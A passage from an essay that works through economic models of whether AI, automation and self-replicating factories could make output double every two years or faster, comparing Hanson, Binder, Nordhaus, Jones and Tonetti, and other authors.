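g + n = s A(s)

The first gives the return that savers demand. Hanson derives the 3% discount rate from an evolutionary argument. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for a child a generation from now half as much as resources today. With a generation of 23 years, that is a discount rate of 3% a year. The other term, a g, accounts for an extra dollar mattering less to someone richer. At 1995 growth rates, a saver who gives up $100 for two years wants about $111 back. If total output doubled every two years, the same saver would want about $206, mostly because they would by then be almost twice as rich and value each dollar about half as much.

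The second equation gives what investors receive, and in the third, the economy grows as fast as saved capital reproduces. A depends on s because people do the best projects first. More saving funds worse projects, and A is the return on the worst project undertaken.

The first two equations give A = (p + a g) / i. Substituting that into the third and collecting the terms in g gives

g = (s p − i n) / (i − a s)

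For 1995, this gives (0.34 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.014) / (0.5 − 0.34) = 0.0032 / 0.16, or 2.0%, the correct value. Hanson's paper has s(p − n) / (i − a s) instead. With a = 1, that is the growth rate of total consumption, g + n, which is 3.4%. The slip doesn't affect his conclusions, because both expressions become very large as s approaches i/a.

### What a two-year doubling requires

With a = 1, growth depends on savings and internality only through their ratio:

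g + n = (p − n) × (s/i) / (1 − s/i)

| s/i | Market return | Growth of total output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (1995) | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 80% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 90% | 16% | 14.4% | 4.8 years |
| 95.6% | 36% | 34.7% | 2 years |
| 98% | 80% | 78% | 11 months |

Hanson describes two modes. In the slow mode, human impatience keeps returns low, and better technology mainly raises saving. In the fast mode, saving can hardly rise further, so better technology raises returns and growth instead.

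For output to double as fast as computing power did, s/i would have to rise from 68% to about 96%, and the market return from 5% to about 36%. If i stayed at 50%, the savings rate s would be 48% and the total return would rise from 10% to 73%.

The hard part of the two-year doubling is finding enough projects with high returns, since people would not have to save much more. The model's figures leave out investment that only replaces worn-out capital. If this is added back at Hanson's depreciation rate of 5% a year, the world already put 56% of its income into capital in 1995, including education and other skills. The two-year doubling needs only 51%, but the return before depreciation has to rise from 15% to 78%.

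A higher i, the share of the total return that investors keep, lowers the total return required but raises the saving required. If investors kept 80%, the total return would have to reach 45% and people would have to save 76%. If they kept 30%, the total return would have to reach 121% and people would have to save 29%.

Hanson concludes that an economic singularity, by which he means g far above p, has three requirements when a = 1. Investment must on balance benefit people other than the investor, savings must be close to i, and the return on the worst investment must become very large. The first is plausible because people copy inventions. Hanson says savings must be "carefully balanced", but the equations also give s = i − (p − n)/A, so savings approach i automatically as the return rises. The return on the worst investment is therefore the hardest requirement to meet.

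### The date of 2150

Hanson inferred the savings fraction from growth rates, using s/i = (g + n) / (p + g). It came to 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Since 1825 it had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 100% around 2150.

The formula for this date does not include i, so the choice of i has no effect unless i changes over time. Population growth matters a great deal. With today's growth rates, about 0.84% for population and 2.1% for output per person, the savings fraction is 58%. It has fallen by ten points since 1995, instead of rising by six as the trend implied. If it resumed the old pace now, the date would move to about 2240. If population stops growing in the 2080s, as the UN projects, and growth per person stays the same, the fraction will fall to 41%.

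The date is also sensitive to weak historical data. Replacing Hanson's doubtful growth figure for 1825 with the 0.1% a year that Bolt and van Zanden found for 1820 to 1850 lowers the 1825 savings fraction to 19%. The line from 1825 to 1995 is then steeper and reaches 100% around 2105.

More fundamentally, extending the line assumes the singularity that it seems to predict. When n is below p, s/i in the formula can reach 100% only if growth becomes infinite. A savings fraction that rises in a straight line towards 100% therefore implies a growth rate proportional to 1 / (t₀ − t), which is hyperbolic growth again. Hanson called the outcome "possible, though not obvious", and it looks less likely now, because total growth is about 3% and on his trend it should have reached 4.6% by 2026.

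### Why a better technology may not raise growth

A new technology could make many investments far more profitable than the market return and still not speed up the economy. Hanson argues that this could happen because few people hold long-term rights to an investment opportunity, so investors race to claim it first.

Suppose a film series costs $100 million to launch. It would earn $5 million a year if a studio started now, or $15 million a year if everyone waited for the market to grow. A studio with an exclusive right to the series might wait, but if any studio can make it, one will start as soon as the return reaches the market rate of 5%, because otherwise a rival will. Competition to start first therefore eliminates the extra return from waiting. Microsoft's dominance in operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but it had first won an open race in which competitors tried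 harder because the prize was large.

As a result, the average return stays close to the market return. In the slow mode, a technology that makes a moderate number of projects much better may not affect growth if investors expect it. To raise growth, it has to create so many good new projects that even the worst project anyone in the world undertakes earns a higher return.

Few technologies apply that widely, and those that do are limited by bottlenecks. Production needs land, energy, raw materials, specialised workers, distribution, courts and regulatory approval, and a large improvement in one of these usually adds little to final output. Hanson's example is electricity, where transport makes up most of the price. If generation were 40% of the bill, free generation would cut the bill by only 40%. He also wrote that computers were getting cheaper very fast, but the cost of training people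 who understood both computers and a particular business was not falling that way.

Time can also be a bottleneck, since faster chips don't make concrete harden or crops ripen any sooner. Hanson saw no single technology that could relieve bottlenecks quickly, though he did not claim that they last forever.

### How fast factories and robots could copy themselves

Machines that could do all human work are an obvious candidate for such a technology, because they would affect nearly every industry. Several writers have estimated how fast an economy run by these machines could reproduce itself.

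*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly a robot could pay for a copy of itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night under expert AI direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it would pay for a copy in five months. But that price is based on existing factories, whose cost owners spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories had to double every year, each robot's price would have to cover about ten times as much of that cost. This raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI managers and engineers would bring it back to about one year.

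Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses better data: the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. Binder finds that output could double roughly every year using only 2017 production methods.

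His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one obstacle at a time.

| Assumptions, each added to the last | Doubling time, plants at current hours | Doubling time, plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
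| Owners consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Consumption makes the most difference. Binder's formula for it, g = (r − p) / a, is Hanson's first equation rearranged. Binder's results correspond to a discount rate (p) of about 10% and a risk aversion (a) of about 1.5.

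The table describes an economy that already specialises in reproducing itself. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with 1% in the United States today. A second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to such an economy, using energy production as the best measure of size. If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. So even after complete automation, the first doubling would take longer than Hanson's two-year target.

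Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months by assuming different production methods. One simple change is to leave out offices that nobody would need. A more surprising one is to return to older methods that use more labour. The von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms have replaced workers with expensive machines. If robots made labour cheap again, a 1947 steel mill with more workers and less equipment could be the better design. These faster estimates combine methods from different decades and assume that much cheaper equipment would work nearly as well, so they are less reliable than the one-year estimate.

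### Robot production so far

Actual robot production grows at very uneven rates. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates output in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Humanoid robots started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, have the slowest growth in the table.

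Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, and they look at wartime precedents. Growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, while synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry despite huge government funding. From the most comparable cases, they infer that output of mature robot types, such as robotic arms, could double every 10 to 16 months. A humanoid robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints, and current world output of these gears would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

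Denain and Rivière consider it plausible that, if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production would reach 5 million to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate mostly leaves out robots that build other robots. It fits Binder's figures for the early years reasonably well, but it covers one product starting from a tiny base, so it doesn't show that steel, electricity and housing could grow as fast.

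### Delays, energy and reinvestment

Critics of Forethought's essay point to several physical limits on growth. One reader notes that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a solar-powered factory could not double faster than that. This limits present panels, but not every possible design. Another reader replies that duckweed, a tiny water plant, doubles within days using sunlight. Binder gets a doubling time of about 1.5 years for an economy that runs on solar power with batteries, and 1.4 years with nuclear power. Oil is also a limit, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves.

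Mines are slower. A third reader says that a new one takes over a decade of exploration and study, 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years to build. Forethought's reply is that a three-year build doesn't prevent annual doubling, since the economy could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. That is correct, but capital tied up in half-built mines produces nothing in the meantime. A one-sector version of Binder's model shows how much this costs. If a unit of capital makes k units of new capital a year, and these take L years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

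g = k e^(−gL)

With k = 0.8, capital doubles in ten months if there is no delay and in 22 months if there is a two-year delay. Making the machines ten times as productive would cut the doubling time to one month without the delay, but only to about eight months with it. This supports Hanson's view of physical timescales. Growth continues despite the delay, but better machines speed it up less and less.

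The essay's longer-run forecast leaves out such limits and extrapolates falling robot costs until there are as many robots as the planet's energy could support. Doubling times fall to a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive case. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the method stops being informative at some point before then. The essay also warns that other equipment could limit growth.

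Forethought also acknowledges that its estimate of a one-year doubling time assumes complete reinvestment. People now consume about 80% of output, and if that continued, doubling would take about five times as long. Binder estimates a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half of its output.

### If machines replace workers

Full automation would remove the bottleneck that Hanson illustrated with computers, because firms could copy trained workers instead of educating them. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers can either assist people or take over their jobs. World product grows by 4.3% a year before the takeover and 45% a year after it, doubling every 18 months. If some jobs stay exclusively human, it doubles every 27 months.

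That result depends heavily on cheaper computers. After the takeover, growth in the model equals

(h + m c) / (1 − k − m),

where h is general technical progress (1% a year) and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (34.7%, a halving every two years). The exponents k and m, 0.5 and 0.27, measure how much output responds to ordinary capital and to computers. With c set to zero, growth is again 4.3%, so machine workers at a constant price would not speed up this economy at all. Binder needs no price fall or other technical progress to get annual doubling.

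Hanson's model and Binder's basic calculation disagree because they assume different returns to scale. Doubling every machine raises output by only 71% in Hanson's model, since the exponents add up to 0.77, but doubles output in Binder's calculation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises growth models that assume doubling the machines doubles output. If the exponents add up to even slightly less than 1, growth from accumulating machines eventually fades, and if they add up to more than 1, output goes to infinity.

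This objection is serious for a permanent growth rate but much weaker for a burst of growth. If the exponents added up to 0.95, output per machine would fall by 29% over ten doublings, a thousandfold expansion. With Hanson's 0.77, it would fall by 80%. Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder's assumption is probably closer to the truth for the first few doublings, apart from oil. The assumption becomes less accurate as land and good ores run short.

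The Foundation also doubts that people would consume so much. If owners kept spending all their income on more machines, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. In Hanson's model, consumption grows as fast as capital, so this objection implies that a is above 1, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. At a = 2, savers would demand a 70% return to save enough for the economy to double every two years. But demand may not come only from consumers. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind, and an arms race could use any amount of steel.

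Binder estimates that an economy running day and night reproduces at 59% a year after mining costs and delays. Using that figure for A in Hanson's equations gives a rough combined result. With p still at 3% and a at 1, output doubles every 2.5 years if investors keep half of the return, and every 1.2 years if they keep all of it. The second case may be more realistic, since someone who copies a familiar factory gives rivals little to learn from. Hanson's requirement of a very high return on the worst investment, which no technology had met in 1998, could therefore be met if machines can do all the work.

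Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder argues that a few remaining human jobs would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The calculation assumes that anyone can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if the task is surgery or approving a nuclear plant.

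Of the bottlenecks Hanson lists, the need for approval is the one automation does least to remove. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes in its fastest cases that there are no regulatory delays, only physical ones such as the time concrete takes to set. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not to stop it, because a place that refused robots would lose investment to one that allowed them. That competition could weaken the rules within a few years, but until then each mine, power line and factory would still need approval.

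## When computing growth passes into economic growth

An economy could speed up by building factories that copy themselves. Computing could also raise growth while people still do much of the work, and growth accounting gives a first estimate of how much. The method multiplies each input's growth rate by its share of national income, then adds technical progress:

growth of output = sum of (income share × growth rate) over all inputs + technical progress

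An input's contribution to economic growth is its own growth rate times its share of national income, if firms keep buying the input until the last dollar spent on it brings in only a dollar of extra output. If the owners of computers receive 5% of national income, 1% more computing raises output by about 0.05%. Computing that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, so it adds 0.05 × 34.7, or about 1.7, percentage points to annual economic growth.

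That is more than half of the world's present growth rate, but the real figure is probably lower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. At that share, computing adds one percentage point a year to economic growth. Installed AI chip capacity is growing much faster and tripled in 2025, but even if AI chips received 1% of world income, they would add only 1.1 points.

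### What happens to the share

This estimate is good for a year or so. Over longer periods the share changes, in a direction that depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. If the quantity of computing relative to other inputs rises by a factor q, computing's income relative to all other income changes by a factor of

q^((σ − 1)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity. The table starts from a 5% share and doubles the relative quantity of computing every two years.

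| Elasticity | Share after 10 years | Points added to growth | Share after 20 years | Points added to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.06 | 0.005% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.7 | 5% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 23% | 8.0 | 63% | 22 |

(The earlier example of computing's share of spending fixed how fast its price fell. This one fixes how fast its quantity grows, so the shares change by different amounts.)

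Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity below 1 predicts a fall in computing's share. If computing doubled every two years relative to everything else from 2000 to 2024, its quantity rose about 4,000-fold, and a drop in its share from 4.3% to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.96. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value they use in their model, the share would have fallen almost to zero. Their explanation is that 0.3 applies to a fixed set of tasks, while people keep finding new tasks for computers. Since 2000, these new uses have almost offset the effect of falling prices on computing's share.

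### Nordhaus's three cases

Growth accounting treats the growth of computing as given, but computers also raise output, and part of that output buys more computers. Nordhaus builds a model around this loop. Output comes from labour and from information capital, K, whose productivity rises at a constant rate h. People save a constant fraction s of output, Y, and the labour force grows at a rate n. If α is capital's share of income, then

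growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

| Elasticity between information capital and labour | Capital's share | Growth of output in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls to 0 | n |
| Exactly 1 | Stays at α | n + hα / (1 − α) |
| Above 1 | Rises to 1 | h + sY/K, where Y/K itself grows at the rate h |

With an elasticity below 1, information capital becomes so plentiful that adding more hardly raises output. Labour then limits output, and output per person stops growing because the model assumes no improvement in workers' own efficiency. With an elasticity of exactly 1, a 5% share and an h of 34.7% add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. This is slightly more than the growth-accounting estimate because people reinvest some of the extra output.

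With an elasticity above 1, the economy eventually consists of information capital producing more information capital. Each unit of capital produces more every year, and people reinvest a constant fraction of the output, so capital grows at an increasing rate. Suppose h is 10% and reinvestment adds 10%, for total growth of 20%. After 7 years, reinvestment adds 20% and total growth is 30%. After 14 years, total growth is 50%. The growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues would call this a Type I explosion.

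Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and 10% annual improvement in information capital. Economic growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, although labour's share of income is close to zero.

Runaway growth takes so long because the elasticity of substitution, 1.25, is only a little above 1. Each doubling of productive information capital relative to labour therefore raises capital's income relative to labour's by only 15%. An input that starts with a 5% share of income needs 31 doublings to reach 80%, or about 62 years at one doubling every two years. With an elasticity of 2, it needs 12.5 doublings, or 25 years. The model's forecasts are very sensitive to this elasticity, which nobody has measured precisely. Nordhaus's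 own review of the American evidence did not reliably distinguish it from 1.

Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour may not apply in future. Trammell and Korinek accept that it is at most 1 today, but define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. They add that this could happen without a sudden breakthrough, because if someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying.

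### Why substitution by consumers is not enough

Consumers could also shift their spending towards whatever computers make cheap. Nordhaus considers an economy that makes information and handicrafts from the same input. If productivity rises by 34.7% a year in information and by 1% in handicrafts, consumption growth falls towards 1% when the two are poor substitutes and rises towards 34.7% when they are good ones.

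Growth driven by consumers substituting information for other goods can never go above 34.7%, because the information people consume does not help produce more information. A film streamed for pleasure adds to consumption once, whereas a computer in a chip factory adds to next year's supply of computers. Growth can be unbounded only if computing is used in production like this. Hanson asked whether the economy could grow as fast as computing. In principle it could if consumers substituted easily, and growth would then also pass Nordhaus's 20% threshold. But people would have to accept ever more information in place of food, housing and care.

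### Machines that take over jobs

In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, computers are expensive at first and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. They make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices do. If wages halved every two years, a worker earning $40,000 would earn $1,250 after ten years. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, workers get richer because machines never replace them perfectly.

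The jump in growth from 4.3% to 45% a year in Hanson's model depends on computer technology improving faster than technology in general after machines have replaced workers. In his formula, each percentage point of annual decline in computer prices adds 0.27 / 0.23, or about 1.2 points, to economic growth. The 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI found for AI chips would give economic growth of 51% a year, and its longer-run estimate of 30% would give 35% (both growth figures are continuous rates).

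Hanson's model depends just as much on a second assumption, that computers receive 27% of income however cheap they become. This amounts to an elasticity of 1. In American business today, computers receive about 3% of income. If the elasticity were below 1, their share would shrink as they got cheaper, and the faster growth would fade.

Land limits growth less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work but land receives a fixed 5% of income. Growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05, so progress of 1% a year gives growth of 20% a year. With labour fixed and capital receiving a third of income, the same progress gives 1.5%. They put the current share of income going to all natural resources below 5%. Land would slow growth much more if its share rose as it became scarce, which would happen if the elasticity of substitution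 between land and machines were below 1.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has had to keep up with pay in industries where productivity rose. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol argued that services whose productivity rises slowly can take a growing share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy, an effect called Baumol's cost disease.

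Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to individual tasks. If production needs every task and one task is a poor substitute for another, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly all of them. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that improve slowly "weak links."

Suppose productivity doubles every two years in tasks that make up 90% of costs and rises by 1% a year in the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and total labour and capital are constant. The slow tasks' effect on economic growth then depends on whether workers and machines can move into them from the fast tasks.

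| Year | Output, nobody moves | Growth | Output, everyone can move | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31% | 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 22% | 4.4 | 28% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 9.0% | 15 | 22% |
| 20 | 12 | 1.4% | 71 | 9.0% |
| 30 | 13 | 1.0% | 121 | 2.8% |

Economic growth starts close to computing's growth rate and eventually falls to that of the slow tasks. The fast tasks become so cheap that they account for hardly any of the cost, so improving them further barely raises output. Infinite productivity in 90% of tasks raises output only tenfold if no workers move to the remaining tasks, and a hundredfold if all of them can. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, these limits fall to 2.7-fold and 27-fold.

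In this example, weak links therefore prevent the economy from permanently growing as fast as computing, but they still allow a burst of very fast growth. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, the economy with free movement grows by more than 20% a year for a decade. Growth stays slow throughout only if the fast tasks are a smaller part of the economy or machines take them over gradually.

Jones and Tonetti work out what happens when the fast tasks are a smaller part. If some tasks account for a fraction f of income, making machines infinitely productive at them multiplies output by

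(1 / (1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

with nobody moving. Software is about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with 0.3. They estimate that everything a remote worker can do on a computer accounts for a third of output. Infinite productivity there would raise output by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% with 0.5 and 3.4-fold with 0.75.

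These calculations leave out new products and any effect on research. Software that cost nothing and worked perfectly would presumably also speed up the design of chips, drugs and machines, but in the formula those design tasks are separate and don't improve.

### How fast machines take over tasks

Jones and Tonetti also model gradual automation. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines' productivity at the tasks they do has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Better machines have raised growth mainly because firms have used them for new tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, overall productivity would have lost at least 87% of its growth since then.

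For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and say how far firms had automated each one at various dates. According to ChatGPT, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually proceeded half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The claim that people improve slowly and machines quickly therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement.

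They then simulate the future twice, both times with an elasticity of 0.3. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
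| Growth per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosion after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

At the pace of private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. The faster simulation shows what would happen if machines in general began to improve like computers. It does not describe the present economy, because it starts at 4.2% growth, more than twice the about 1.8% that the IMF's 2026 forecast implies for the United States.

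For a case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, that measures how strongly ideas, automation and investment reinforce one another. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. Private business gives a Φ of 0.95. With population growth of 1%, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, though the economy takes centuries to get there. The computer industry gives 2.06. A Φ of 0.90 would lower the long-run rate from 19% to 9%, and anything above 1 would remove the limit, so their data cannot settle whether growth eventually explodes. Their finding that any acceleration would be slow is much less sensitive to small errors in Φ.

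In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), each task produces data that machines can learn from, and the data never wears out. Machines improve at the tasks they already do and take over new ones. Once people can reinvest in capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Unlike Nordhaus's model, this one doesn't need an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 from the start. Machines and people can replace each other within each task, and that eventually matters more than how well one task replaces another.

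The same model also gives reasons to expect a slow process. If the amount of capital is fixed, people keep doing a long tail of tasks, because machines that could do them would still cost more. Workers gain little in the long run, since their work supplies the data used to train the machines that replace them.

### When machines do the research

So far we have mostly taken the rate of technological progress as given. If AI also does research, growth in AI can offset the decline in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured. R is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, when both are steady. Erdil and Besiroglu take an R of 0.32 for the American economy from Bloom's work. At that value, technology improves by 1.7% a year if research effort doubles every 13 years. If AI did all the research and its effort doubled every two years, technology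 would eventually improve by 11% a year, even though ideas would be just as hard to find.

That growth would be fast but steady, because the effort grows at a fixed rate. An explosion requires output to pay for more research, which raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A K^β,

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If society doubles both its machines and its research effort, output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(β + R). The condition for explosive growth is therefore

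β + R > 1.

With R at 0.32, β has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If doubling every machine doubles output, β is 1 and each doubling of inputs eventually raises output 2.5-fold. The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.77, which would also be enough. His growth rate stays constant only because he treats technical progress as coming from outside the economy.

AI workers could restore the feedback loop that, in Davidson's account, ended when higher output stopped producing more people. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. They themselves give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, though they warn against confidence in that number.

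They also show that growth could pass 30% a year with no technical progress at all, if AI workers were cheap enough. The condition on the cost of an AI worker is

cost ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

The cost estimate is based on the price of hardware and the computation that a human brain performs, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the resulting cost of about $15,000, saving 20% of output is enough to meet the condition. At $50,000 the required saving rate is 46%, and at $150,000 it is 100%. Hardware has become somewhat cheaper since the estimate was made. The bigger uncertainty is whether software can do a worker's job with as little computation as a brain uses, because the condition would fail if it needed ten times as much.

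### Feedback within AI research

AI research might accelerate before the rest of the economy does. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the simplest argument. Once AI does all AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. Progress keeps accelerating if R, the number of times algorithm quality doubles for each doubling of research inputs, is above 1. If quality doubled while inputs rose by half, R would be 1.7. If inputs quadrupled instead, R would be 0.5, and progress would slow unless someone added more chips.

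An R measured in the past may be too high for a workforce of AI researchers. A thousand copies running side by side may achieve less than one running a thousand times faster, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also objects to the simple model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, the research output from a unit of computation on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Greater efficiency works like population growth among AI researchers, without giving them new abilities.

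AI labs report that AI already speeds up their research, but that doesn't establish an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a feedback loop as any case where a system's output becomes an input to its later development, and AI has long had such loops. Progress is self-sustaining only if it would accelerate without growth in human labour or computing from outside. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. It also notes that feedback through the wider economy could ease bottlenecks, because higher output pays for more computing and data.

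The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reaching infinity is harder than recent economic models suggest. He emphasises that each round of the feedback loop takes time. If each round doubles AI capability but takes at least three months, because someone has to train and test a new model, capability can grow at most 16-fold a year, which is very fast but still exponential. Ord also notes that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, as in Nordhaus's model with an elasticity above 1.

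### Where the figure of 13% comes from

Among recent results, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, gives the lowest threshold for explosive growth. Its model links several research sectors, including software and computer hardware, with the production of ordinary goods. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of workers' tasks that AI takes over. If AI takes over the same share in every sector, 13% is enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

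A comparison with Erdil and Besiroglu's condition helps to explain why the new model's threshold is so low. If capital receives a third of income, and each task that AI takes over moves its share of income from labour to capital, AI would have to take over about half of workers' tasks to raise β to 0.68. In the new model, far fewer are enough, probably because it includes computer hardware, where returns to research have diminished much more slowly than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

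The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks, so slow human tasks never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important. With an elasticity below 1, AI workers would become less valuable as they multiplied, and growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly. Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation can offset this loss of value.

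History suggests that the elasticity matters a great deal. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, American firms have automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks every year since 1950, or 13% every eight years, yet growth did not explode. The comparison is imperfect because past automation did comparatively little research work, and the model requires AI to take over research tasks too. An elasticity of 1 implies that each round of automation permanently moves income from labour to capital. If that had happened, workers' share of income would now be less than a third of its 1950 level, but it has fallen far less.

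Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to become infinite. Davidson and colleagues also describe a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They call this case illustrative, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

### Which numbers the two sides dispute

| Quantity | Value that allows fast growth | Value that keeps growth slow |
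|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 1 (Davidson and colleagues) | 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) |
| Tasks machines can eventually do | All of them (Farboodi and colleagues) | 97% (one of Jones and Tonetti's cases) |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | 4.2% or more | 1.7% |
| R for AI algorithms, with a fixed stock of chips | Above 1 | Below 1 |

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to the importance economists give to weak links. That fairly describes the elasticity, but Jones and Tonetti get both a century of slow growth and infinite income before 2060 from the same elasticity of 0.3, depending on how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

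Bayesian Investor disputes that speed in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. The essay gives their fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, above the 9.6% in the March version of their paper. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) replies to such expectations that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix a computer should invert, even though the inversion itself is almost instant.

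Jones and Tonetti's equations also give the rate of automation needed for the economy to grow as fast as computing. If capital's share of income stays steady, growth in output per worker is roughly 0.5% plus 1.43 times the rate of automation. For output to double every two years, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. After ten years at that pace, people would be doing less than a tenth of the tasks they do now.

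## Checking economic data for signs of acceleration

Computing power can grow rapidly for decades without speeding up economic growth, so forecasters need signs that its growth is spreading to the rest of the economy, preferably ones that appear before economic growth accelerates.

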